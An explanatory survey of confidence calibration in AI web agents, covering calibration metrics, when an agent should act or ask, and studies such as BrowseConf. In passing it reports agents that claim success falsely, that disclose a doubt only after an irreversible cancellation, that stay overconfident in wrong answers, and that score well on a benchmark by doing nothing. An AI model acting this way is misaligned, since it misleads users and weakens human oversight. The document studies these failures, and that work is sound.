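# Confidence and accuracy in AI agents that act on the web

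## What web agents are and what it means for their confidence to be calibrated

A web agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading web pages and acting on them to carry out a user's request. Commercial agents already handle job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake forms, as Cheong, Zhang and colleagues report in *GapLeak* (2026). The user often gets the result without having watched the steps. How much to trust that result depends on how confident the agent appears and whether that confidence matches how often it is right.

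Statisticians call that match calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days they gave an 80% chance of rain. The same test applies to an agent that is 80% confident it bought the right shoes. An agent is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than the share of cases it gets right.

### The agent loop

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the current page and its model chooses one action. Browser software carries out the action, and the resulting page becomes the next observation. The cycle repeats until the agent chooses to stop or reaches a step limit. In the formal definition in *Read More, Think More* (2026), the choice at step t depends on the instruction, the current observation, and all earlier observations and actions. An observation may be the page's HTML code, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact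 outline of the page's buttons, links and text. The agent can click, type, scroll, change tabs and go back, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard.

Many agents also write a short thought before they act, a design that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The thought adds text to the record that the model reads at the next step, but it doesn't affect the page.

Buying something shows the loop at work. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and collected 12,087 shopping instructions from crowd workers. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts on a search page and types a query. From the list of results it opens one pair, selects the color, perhaps looks through the detailed description for the word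 "waterproof", and returns to the item page. Then it clicks Buy, which ends the run. (A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the end; papers often call its record a trajectory.)

WebShop scores a purchase by how much of the request it meets. This request has four requirements: two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the color) and the price. A waterproof black-and-blue pair with hard soles at 80 dollars scores 3/4, and only a full score counts as success. An agent that skipped the description could easily buy that pair. The Buy button works for any pair, so nothing on the screen would warn the agent of its mistake.

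### Searching and acting

Researchers use the term "web agent" differently. Cheong and colleagues reserve it for systems that click, fill in forms and submit them, as opposed to assistants that retrieve and summarize pages. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction. A broader definition that includes both is more useful for questions of confidence, since both can be confident and wrong. It covers search agents and action agents. A search agent produces an answer without changing any site. *WebLeaper* (2025) models a search agent's run as a question followed by rounds of thought, search and observation, ending with a set of collected items. An action agent changes something for the user, such as an order, a booking, a message or a setting.

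Tasks that ask for information and tasks that change a website need different checks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes 812 tasks of both kinds on a set of realistic websites. If the task is to find the date the user last bought shampoo, the agent's text is compared with a reference answer. If the task is to place an order or delete a spammer's reviews, a program inspects the site itself, often its database, to see whether the order exists or the reviews are gone.

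They also leave different things behind when they go wrong. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, split an agent's state into what it believes and what it has changed in the world. Beliefs always roll back, because anyone can cut the offending text out of the model's context. Changes to the world roll back only as far as the action permits, and Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes on that basis:

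- Idempotent actions, such as fetching a page, change nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a file undoes creating it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the outcome acceptable. The user can cancel a booked ticket and pay the fee.
- Irreversible actions allow no repair at a tolerable cost. A settled payment is one example, and the deletion of data without a backup is another.

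These classes belong to the tools and sites. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it cannot recall a payment that has settled.

Harmless and consequential actions often sit side by side on a web page. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites by consequence. Typing a review without submitting it counts as safe, adding an item to a cart as low risk, and posting the review, sending an email or deleting an account as high risk. Zheng and colleagues add that even placing an order can be high-stakes, depending on the context. *WebOperator* (2025) distinguishes more simply between actions that affect only the page's temporary state, such as scrolling or opening a menu, and those that affect something persistent, such as submitting a form.

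A false statement can also do damage if the user relies on it, but the user can check the source first. Once an agent has clicked, a check can only limit the damage. Lin, Lan and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that two runs with an equal chance of failure may deserve different treatment, because opening the wrong file is easy to reverse and sending an email to the wrong person may not be.

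### Three signs of confidence, and other ways to read it

The most explicit sign of confidence is a number, such as "95%" when the model is asked how likely it is that the order is right. Papers call this verbalized confidence; stated confidence is a plainer name. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, obtain it by showing the model the record of its own run up to the last action. The model answers yes or no to whether the task succeeded and gives a probability for that answer, so a "no" at 80% counts as 20% confidence in success. The method takes little computation and works with any model that produces text. However, the model generates the number as it does any other text, and Lin and colleagues note that models favor high, round figures and that the wording of the question affects the answer. Stated confidence may also match success rates over many cases without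 reflecting anything inside the model in a particular case.

Acting without asking is also a sign of confidence. Suppose the sneakers come in a size 9 and the shop does not specify whether the size is American or British. An agent could refuse, ask the user or hand the purchase over, all of which count as abstention. If it clicks Buy, it has treated the question as settled. This evidence is harder to interpret than a numerical confidence score, because an agent may act on a weak guess when a mistake would do little harm. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives a hint of this. When the request was reversible instead of irreversible, four of the 13 agents tested acted more often in one of the test conditions, by 21 to 44 percentage points. The paper also shows an agent mentioning a complication only after acting. In one condition with an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B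 mentioned the other possible match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

An agent also expresses confidence when it says it has completed a task, as in "I have placed your order." The statement contains no percentage, but it expresses no doubt, so a tester can reasonably score it as 100% confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan point out that a tool-using agent's closing message is often only a self-report of the actions on which success depends. The site's own records show whether the task was completed, and a claim of completion that they contradict is a false success.

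The signs of an agent's confidence can disagree within one run. If asked, an agent might give a 70% chance that a purchase is the right one, yet click Buy without consulting anyone and then report the order without mentioning its uncertainty. Measuring one sign therefore gives only weak evidence about the others.

Researchers can also estimate an agent's confidence without relying on what it states. Language models produce text in small units called tokens and assign each a probability, so one method uses the probabilities of the tokens that make up an action. These probabilities can mislead, because a model choosing between two equally good pairs of sneakers will give each a low probability, although either would satisfy the user.

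Another method runs the task several times and measures how much the attempts agree. Bouchard and Chauhan compare which tools each attempt used, or have a second model judge whether two attempts reached the same outcome. Agreement is harder to define for actions than for sentences. Lin and colleagues give the example of two different database queries that return the same result. Identical calls to a service can also return different results if something has changed between them. On a live shopping site, three extra attempts at a purchase can place three extra orders, so the method is better suited to simulators and search agents.

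A last method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Probes need little enough computation to run at every step, but they require access to the model's internals, which is unavailable for many deployed agents. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found none that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can also predict whether an agent's actions are correct over a long run.

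Bouchard and Chauhan tested stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between repeated runs on five models, using customer-service and function-calling tasks rather than web pages. Stated confidence was the best of the methods that take little compute in most settings, and agreement between runs was often the best overall. How well token probabilities worked depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across steps. The error bars are wide, so the ranking is tentative, and no method was reliable for every model and task.

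### Measuring calibration and ranking

Whatever the source of the confidence, the scoring is the same. Write c for the confidence in a case and Y for the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Confidence is calibrated if, for every level p that the agent uses,

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, apply this condition to a whole run, with Y recording whether the task succeeded. (Confidence in the single steps of a run is a separate matter, and good calibration there does not carry over automatically.)

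Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the condition into a single figure. The tester sorts n cases into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right outcomes in each group, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

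Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − Yᵢ)².

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where a tie counts as half:

AUROC = Pr(cᵢ > cⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0) + ½ Pr(cᵢ = cⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0).

A value of 1 means that every success outranks every failure, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

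An agent that makes ten purchases, states 95% confidence in each and gets six right has an ECE of 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, because all ten fall in one group. Each success adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.3625. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same six successes.

| Confidence in ten purchases, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
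|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all ten | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the six right, 92% for the four wrong | 0.374 | 0.339 | 1 |

The agent that always reports 60% confidence has no calibration gap and the best Brier score of the three. But its confidence can't help decide which purchases to check, because it is the same for good and bad ones. The third agent has the worst ECE, but it gives every good purchase a higher confidence than every bad one.

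The Brier score combines these two qualities, and a decomposition that Lin and colleagues trace to Murphy (1973) separates them. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures, plus a fixed term that depends only on the success rate. With six successes in ten, the fixed term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first agent has a penalty of 0.35² = 0.1225 and no credit. The 60% agent has neither a penalty nor a credit, so its score is 0.24. The third agent gets the full credit of 0.24, but its penalty for putting 92% on four purchases that were all wrong is larger.

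The value of calibration and of good ranking depends on how the user acts on the agent's confidence. Suppose a wrong purchase costs 30 dollars to put right, while asking the user takes attention worth 3 dollars and always prevents the mistake. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, so a sensible rule is to buy without asking only above 90% confidence. Under that rule, the first agent buys all ten pairs, and its four mistakes cost 120 dollars. The 60% agent asks every time, which costs 30 dollars. The third agent also buys all ten and costs 120 dollars. If someone notices the pattern in its confidence and raises the threshold to 95%, it buys six pairs and asks about the other four, which costs 12 dollars. In this example, good ranking can save more money than calibration, but only after someone adjusts the threshold to suit the agent.

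Correcting the scale of an agent's confidence is often easier than improving how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested tool-using agents on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and used the token probabilities of the last step as the measure of confidence. The ECE was 0.424. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all the confidences with one fitted parameter, cut it by about two thirds, to 0.139. The AUROC, which measures this separation, barely changed, going from 0.614 to 0.610.

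ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. If one group covers everything from 90% to 100%, the third agent's ECE falls from 0.374 to 0.362. Small samples are a larger concern. If the first agent's 95% confidence were accurate, there would be only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of six or fewer successes in ten purchases. Ten purchases are therefore enough to show that the agent is overconfident, but far too few to show by how much, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

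### The recurring test settings

Six test settings recur in this research. Only some involve web pages, and no mistaken purchase or message reaches a real shop or recipient in any of them.

- BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, and the tests modeled on it ask search agents for a short fact that takes long browsing to find and little effort to check.
- WebShop is the simulated shop of the sneaker example, where the agent must buy a product that fits a written request.
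- WebArena consists of working replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system, which Zhou and colleagues packaged so that testers can run them on their own machines and reset them.
- τ²-bench has no web pages. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, make the agent a customer-service representative for a retailer, an airline or a telecom company, with a database to edit, a policy to follow and a simulated customer to talk to. In the telecom tasks the customer also has things to do, such as switching off airplane mode.
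- AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, among them counterparts of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, for about 100 fictitious users. By the description in *Position* (2026), a paper on evolving agents, the agent writes code that calls the apps directly, and the benchmark has 750 tasks.
- ALFWorld is the furthest from the web. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turned six types of household chore, such as washing an apple and putting it in the fridge, into a text game with a matching 3D simulation.

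## Theory: why confidence in single steps does not carry over to a whole task

A web agent may take dozens of steps to complete a purchase, but the user cares only about the purchase. The simplest way to turn confidence in each step into confidence in the whole task is to multiply the steps' probabilities of success. If an agent takes twenty steps and each has a 98% chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the agent would fail about a third of such tasks.

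This calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, twenty steps that each succeed 98% of the time can give any overall success rate from 60% to 98%. The rate is 60% if no run contains more than one failure, because the twenty risks of 2% then add up to 40%. It is 98% if all the failures fall in the same 2% of runs.

### Calibrated steps, wrong total

Lin and colleagues use a two-step example to show that an agent can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still get the wrong probability for the whole task if it multiplies its step confidences. Both steps depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both succeed on heads, each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50% confidence in each is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the task succeeds whenever the coin lands heads, so the true chance is 1/2. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads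 and step 2 on tails, 50% is still correct for each step and the product is still 1/4, but the steps can never both succeed, so the true chance is 0.

Shopping can produce both patterns. An agent that has misread the user's shoe size will order sneakers and then sandals in the wrong size. An agent whose budget covers only one of two items cannot buy the second after buying the first.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

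Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example this comes to 1/4 + ρ/4, which is 1/2 when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1.

The chance that a whole task succeeds can be found by multiplying the chance that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. If a single coin flip decides both steps of a task, and both succeed on heads, this gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Step-level calibration does not provide these conditional chances, because it averages over all runs, including those in which an earlier step failed.

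Errors in an agent run can become correlated in several ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes contamination, where the agent reuses a wrong result; drift away from the original goal; and cascades, where one error influences several later events. It separates these from repeated exposure, which only means that a longer run has more opportunities for error. Multiplying the success probabilities of the individual steps accounts only for repeated exposure.

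When one error makes later errors more likely, failures cluster in the same runs, and more runs finish without any. Multiplying the true success rates of the steps then underestimates how often the whole task succeeds. So if the product of an agent's stated confidences is far too high, this kind of correlation cannot be the reason, and the stated confidences themselves are the first thing to check. For example, if an agent states 98% confidence at each of twenty steps but succeeds at only 93% of them, its confidences multiply to 67%, while the success rates multiply to 23%. Lin and colleagues point out that inflated step confidence makes the product too high while correlated errors make it too low, and they found both effects in real runs. A product that looks about right may therefore contain two errors that cancel.

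### Long tasks, retries and the definition of a successful step

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the product of the steps' success rates can be from the true chance of success. For a task of T steps,

gap ≤ Σₖ |ρₖ| √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁), summed from k = 2 to T.

Here pₖ is the success rate of step k, Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that every earlier step succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between succeeding at step k and having succeeded at all earlier steps. The last factor grows as Rₖ₋₁ falls.

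Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time and every ρₖ is 0.13, a weak correlation. Over two steps, the gap is at most 1.3 percentage points. Over twenty steps, the limit on the gap exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The product might still be close to the truth on a long task, but the limit doesn't guarantee it. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may be better to fit confidence directly to the outcomes of whole runs when enough labeled runs exist. Estimating the conditional chances instead takes a lot of data, because only about 135 of 1,000 runs in this example would reach step 20 without an error.

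The coin example scores each step by its own local goal, such as putting the right item in the cart. A tester could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterward. If the budget covers only one item, buying the first would then count as a failure, and the agent's 50% confidence in that step would no longer be calibrated. Lin and colleagues conclude that non-composition results from the local definition, which seems too strong. If both steps succeed on heads, the new definition changes none of the labels, and the product of the two confidences is still 1/4 when the true chance of success is 1/2. The new definition is also hard to apply, as they acknowledge, because nobody can observe during a run whether the task can still succeed, and estimating that was the original problem.

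Another assumption, that one failed step ruins the task, does not hold for agents that can retry. If the agent in the opening example noticed every failure and could retry each step once, with an independent 98% chance of success, its overall success rate would rise from 67% to 99%. Agents can retry many web steps, for example by reloading a page or correcting a search. But this works only when the agent notices the failure and can undo it, and an agent that is wrongly sure it chose the right shoes has no reason to try again.

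### When to act and when to ask

The rule of buying shoes without asking only above 90% confidence followed from a 30-dollar mistake and a 3-dollar question. For the general case, let p be the chance that the purchase is right, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking. Assume for now that asking always prevents the mistake. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and asking costs c, so acting is better only if

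p > 1 − c/L.

If a wrong flight booking costs 500 dollars and asking the user a question takes 2 dollars' worth of attention, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 2/500 = 99.6%. This threshold depends on the stakes and not on the agent, as in the classic rule for abstaining that Lin and colleagues trace to Chow (1970).

An agent that reports 99.9% confidence in its flight bookings will book without asking, because by its own figures the expected cost of booking is 50 cents and a question costs 2 dollars. If it is right only 90% of the time, the expected cost is 50 dollars. Over a hundred bookings, the user loses 5,000 dollars instead of the 200 that asking would have cost. Overconfidence costs money only when it raises the agent's reported confidence above the threshold for booking without asking. An equally accurate agent that reports 99% is also badly overconfident,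 but this does no damage here because 99% is below the threshold, so the agent asks.

Users do not catch every mistake, however. If a user who is asked catches a share s of them, asking costs c plus the expected cost of the mistakes that slip through, (1 − s)(1 − p)L. Acting is then better if

p > 1 − c/(sL).

The threshold is lower when the user catches fewer mistakes, because a question that rarely prevents a mistake is less useful. The table shows this for the 500-dollar booking and the agent that is right 90% of the time.

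| Share of mistakes the user catches | Act without asking above | Saved per booking by asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6% | $48.00 |
| 50% | 99.2% | $23.00 |
| 13.6% | 97.1% | $4.80 |
| 5% | 92.0% | $0.50 |

The two lowest shares come from coding, where people approve or reject the commands an agent wants to run. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They caught roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A software classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but adds that most of these are probably for routine commands. These figures are only a rough guide to what a shopper would catch, because Anthropic was explaining why it had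 made fewer prompts the default, and web users may behave differently.

Studies of people checking agents' work also give reasons to doubt that a question always helps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which is closer to web use, participants checked the work of an agent that operates a computer and missed small but important errors. A new display that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

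If users catch a smaller share of mistakes as an agent asks more questions, each needless question makes the next one less useful. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do a task alone than check every step. Better ranking of doubtful cases can reduce how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

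### Whether stepping in would change the outcome

Using a single share s for every case is still too simple. If the shop doesn't specify which country's size 9 it sells, the user probably doesn't know either, and the shop's size chart would be more help. If the user asked for "the blue ones" and the shop has two blue pairs, the user can tell the agent which pair they meant. The agent may be equally uncertain in both cases, but asking the user is useful only in the second.

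Lin and colleagues therefore base the decision on what they call intervention advantage. For an intervention i, such as asking, handing over or stopping, and the history h of the run so far, it is

Aᵢ(h) = E[U | do i, h] − E[U | continue, h],

where U is the value of the outcome to the user. It measures how much better things are expected to turn out if someone steps in now than if the agent carries on. If U does not already include the cost of stepping in, the advantage must exceed that cost.

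Suppose two flight bookings each have an 82% chance of ending in a 500-dollar mistake, an expected loss of 410 dollars. In the first, the agent has not paid yet, and a 20-dollar handover would cut the risk to 10%. The expected loss would fall to 50 dollars, a net saving of 340 dollars after the cost of the handover. In the second, the agent has already bought a nonrefundable ticket, probably for the wrong date, so a handover would only add 20 dollars to the loss. A rule based only on risk would have to treat both bookings the same way. A more accurate risk estimate would not help, because 82% is already correct for both.

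Lin and colleagues take the idea from *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tested it in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. Zhang and colleagues replayed runs to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among the states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions, because recalibration changes the scores but not their order. Training the same predictor on the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure cut the average loss compared with the best option from 0.513 to 0.094 on their utility scale.

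In a later experiment, a stronger model replaced the perfect expert on 300 new tasks. A controller trained on the value of stepping in handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% of its tasks succeeded. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks. The training method also needs an environment that can return to the same state several times, which a live shop does not allow.

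Stepping in can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the tradeoff with three rates. If f is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues and d the share of good runs that it spoils, then

change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d,

which is positive only if f > d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. This one failed about 89% of the time, and its success rate rose by 2.8 points in the full test. On a question-answering benchmark, the same kind of intervention cut another agent's success rate from 64% to about 38%. The model that predicted the failures was good at it, with an overall AUROC of 0.94. These interventions were automatic warnings and reversals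 of the last action, which are cruder than a question to the user, but a user can also talk an agent out of the right purchase.

Waiting may give the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but Lin and colleagues note that deferring is most valuable before the agent commits itself and may become less valuable as side effects accumulate. A confidence estimate made at the end of a run cannot prevent a payment the agent has already made.

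### Why rewarding outcomes alone favors guessing

Training and testing shape whether an agent asks at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a chance p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)k on average, which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, which is the act-or-ask threshold applied to test answers.

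The scoring rule can change which system looks better. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer 4,326 factual questions, then tested a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered the ordinary accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.61. When each error lost one point, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who chose models by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. The models still guessed when told about larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

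A reward that depends only on the outcome affects an agent's three signs of confidence differently. It does not depend on stated confidence, so an agent that gets the order right receives the same reward whether it reports 60% or 99%. It favors acting over giving up. Its effect on claims of completion depends on the checker. A program that inspects the shop's database gives no credit for a false claim, but a grader that reads only the final message might. Rewards can be designed to encourage calibration, but a reward for success alone gives the model no reason to report doubt.

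In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) extend the argument to agents. They note that a WebArena agent that spends extra turns checking its work risks hitting the step limit and getting no credit. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card number. An agent with a 10% chance of getting a 500-dollar booking right earns 0.1 points on average by acting and none by stopping, even though acting loses the user 450 dollars on average.

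The argument is incomplete for agents because asking usually pauses a task without ending it, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian themselves stress. If an answer raises the chance of success from 60% to 95%, an outcome-only reward favors asking. That can happen in τ²-bench, which has a simulated customer, but not in WebArena, where there is nobody to ask. An agent can even earn credit for doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that an agent giving empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, presumably because the correct outcome in many tasks was to change nothing. So the case for guessing is strongest where questions go unanswered and the task always requires a change. Where questions are useful and carry no penalty, an outcome-only reward could produce an agent that asks too much, since the reward ignores the demands on the user's attention.

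### What theory alone cannot show

Training may not produce the behavior that an incentive rewards most. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' argument, reproduces OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. This finding is consistent with the argument but doesn't isolate the cause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to human raters' tendency to prefer confident answers as another possible cause.

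Using the formulas also requires data from observation, such as how strongly errors cluster on real websites and how many mistakes a shopper catches. Some of this data is hard to get. Even if an agent never made a mistake, a tester would need about 750 independent bookings to be 95% sure that its success rate was above the 99.6% threshold.

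## Controlled measurement: stated confidence of agents that search the web

Search agents are the easiest web agents to test for calibration, because a grader can check each short answer and repeating a run does no harm. Researchers usually ask the agent for a confidence score along with its answer.

### Scores after a long search

Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, ran this kind of test on BrowseComp's questions about hard-to-find facts, using two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both could search Google and visit pages. The system prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for how sure the model was of it. Asking for the number did not seem to hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 30.5% of the questions right, and its developer reports 30.0%.

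Both models were far too confident. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score from 90 to 94, it was right 53% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b was right less often in that range. Higher scores did still indicate more accurate answers. Almost no answer with a score below 70 was right, so a user could discard those answers and lose very few correct ones. Above 95, accuracy was more than double each model's overall average.

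In one run, the agent gave its answer a high confidence score despite unresolved doubts. The task was to find a short film about a bullied high schooler, with the director identified only through relatives and other works. After 71 steps, the agent settled on *Dead Kids* and gave it a score of 82, although the agent noted in its reasoning that this was a feature film and unlikely to count as a short. A fresh attempt found the right film, *Lipstick*, in 18 steps and gave it 96.

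### Retrying when the score is low

Ou and colleagues used the scores to decide when an agent should try again. The method accepts the agent's first answer if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the agent tries again until an answer reaches the threshold or it has made ten attempts. If no answer reaches the threshold, the method uses the one with the highest score.

Ou and colleagues set the threshold by running each model on 500 questions from a different set and looking for the lowest score above which accuracy beat the model's average by a chosen percentage. The threshold does not treat the score as a probability. If a model gets 30% right overall and the chosen percentage is 20%, answers above the threshold need to be right only 36% of the time. In one of their worked examples, a score of 92 was still too low to accept.

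The experiment compared three kinds of retry, in which the agent started from scratch, received a summary of the previous attempt, or received its earlier low-scoring answers with an instruction to find a different answer. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts per question in brackets.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
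| Majority vote of ten attempts | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
| Vote of ten, weighted by confidence | 52.2% (10) | 38.7% (10) |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.76) | 41.3% (5.67) |
| Retry with a summary | 48.7% (3.31) | 40.1% (5.55) |
| Retry with earlier answers ruled out | 54.5% (3.87) | 41.8% (5.72) |
| At least one of ten attempts right | 70.3% (10) | 68.6% (10) |

The best result, 54.5%, reflects more than the use of confidence, because ruling out earlier answers also pushes the agent toward new ones. Comparing the two votes better isolates the effect of confidence, since both use ten attempts and differ only in whether answers are weighted by confidence. Weighting added 4.7 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The main benefit of retrying is that it takes fewer attempts. For gpt-oss-120b, retrying from scratch matched the weighted vote with fewer than four attempts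 instead of ten.

The method worked less well for DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar set of questions in Chinese. The weighted and unweighted votes tied at 59.9%. Ruling out earlier answers scored only 54.3%, plausibly because some of the rejected answers were right. Ou and colleagues point out that a summary of a failed attempt can make the model overconfident in the same wrong answer.

### The effect of forbidding "I cannot find an answer"

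*BrowseConf* also prompted the agent to assume that every question has an answer and never to reply that it could not find one. As a result, when a search failed, the agent guessed and gave its guess a confidence score.

This could distort the results in two ways. Guesses with high scores, such as *Dead Kids* at 82, make the agent look more overconfident than it would if it could give up. Guesses with low scores make the ranking look better, because they are easy to tell apart from answers based on some evidence. The near-zero accuracy below 70 may largely reflect runs in which the agent found nothing, in which case low scores partly replace the sentence it was forbidden to write.

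The instruction also implies that an answer exists, which justifies more confidence in a partial match. That assumption holds for BrowseComp but not for a shopper who wants a product that no shop sells. Ou and colleagues kept the ban on giving up in the prompt they used without confidence scores, so their results can't show how much the ban matters. Running the same questions with permission to give up would show its effect.

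### Search tools and code tools

Searching might itself make a model surer of its mistakes. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a pilot study with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The model answered from memory, with a tool the prompt told it to use, and with the same tool after reinforcement learning had taught it to use the tool well. The tool was a search engine for factual questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and a code interpreter for mathematics (two years of the AIME competition and MATH-500).

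Xuan and colleagues then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong under all three conditions. Using the same questions each time keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison.

| Confidence in wrong answers | From memory | Tool by prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
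| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Both differences, between answering from memory and using the tool after training, were statistically significant.

Xuan and colleagues attribute this to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, which signals that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, even if it is irrelevant, and the model may treat any returned text as support for its answer. The act of searching may also make the model more confident, as if it had checked its answer carefully. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes faults that fit this account. Some agents rely on search snippets without opening the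 pages, or stop before they have enough evidence.

The pilot can't confirm the explanation, however, because the tool and the subject changed together. No condition gave the model a search engine for mathematics or code for factual questions. Starting confidence also differed between the subjects. Confidence in wrong mathematical answers began at about 0.97, which left little room for it to rise, and fell only to 0.87 to 0.89, about where it began on factual questions.

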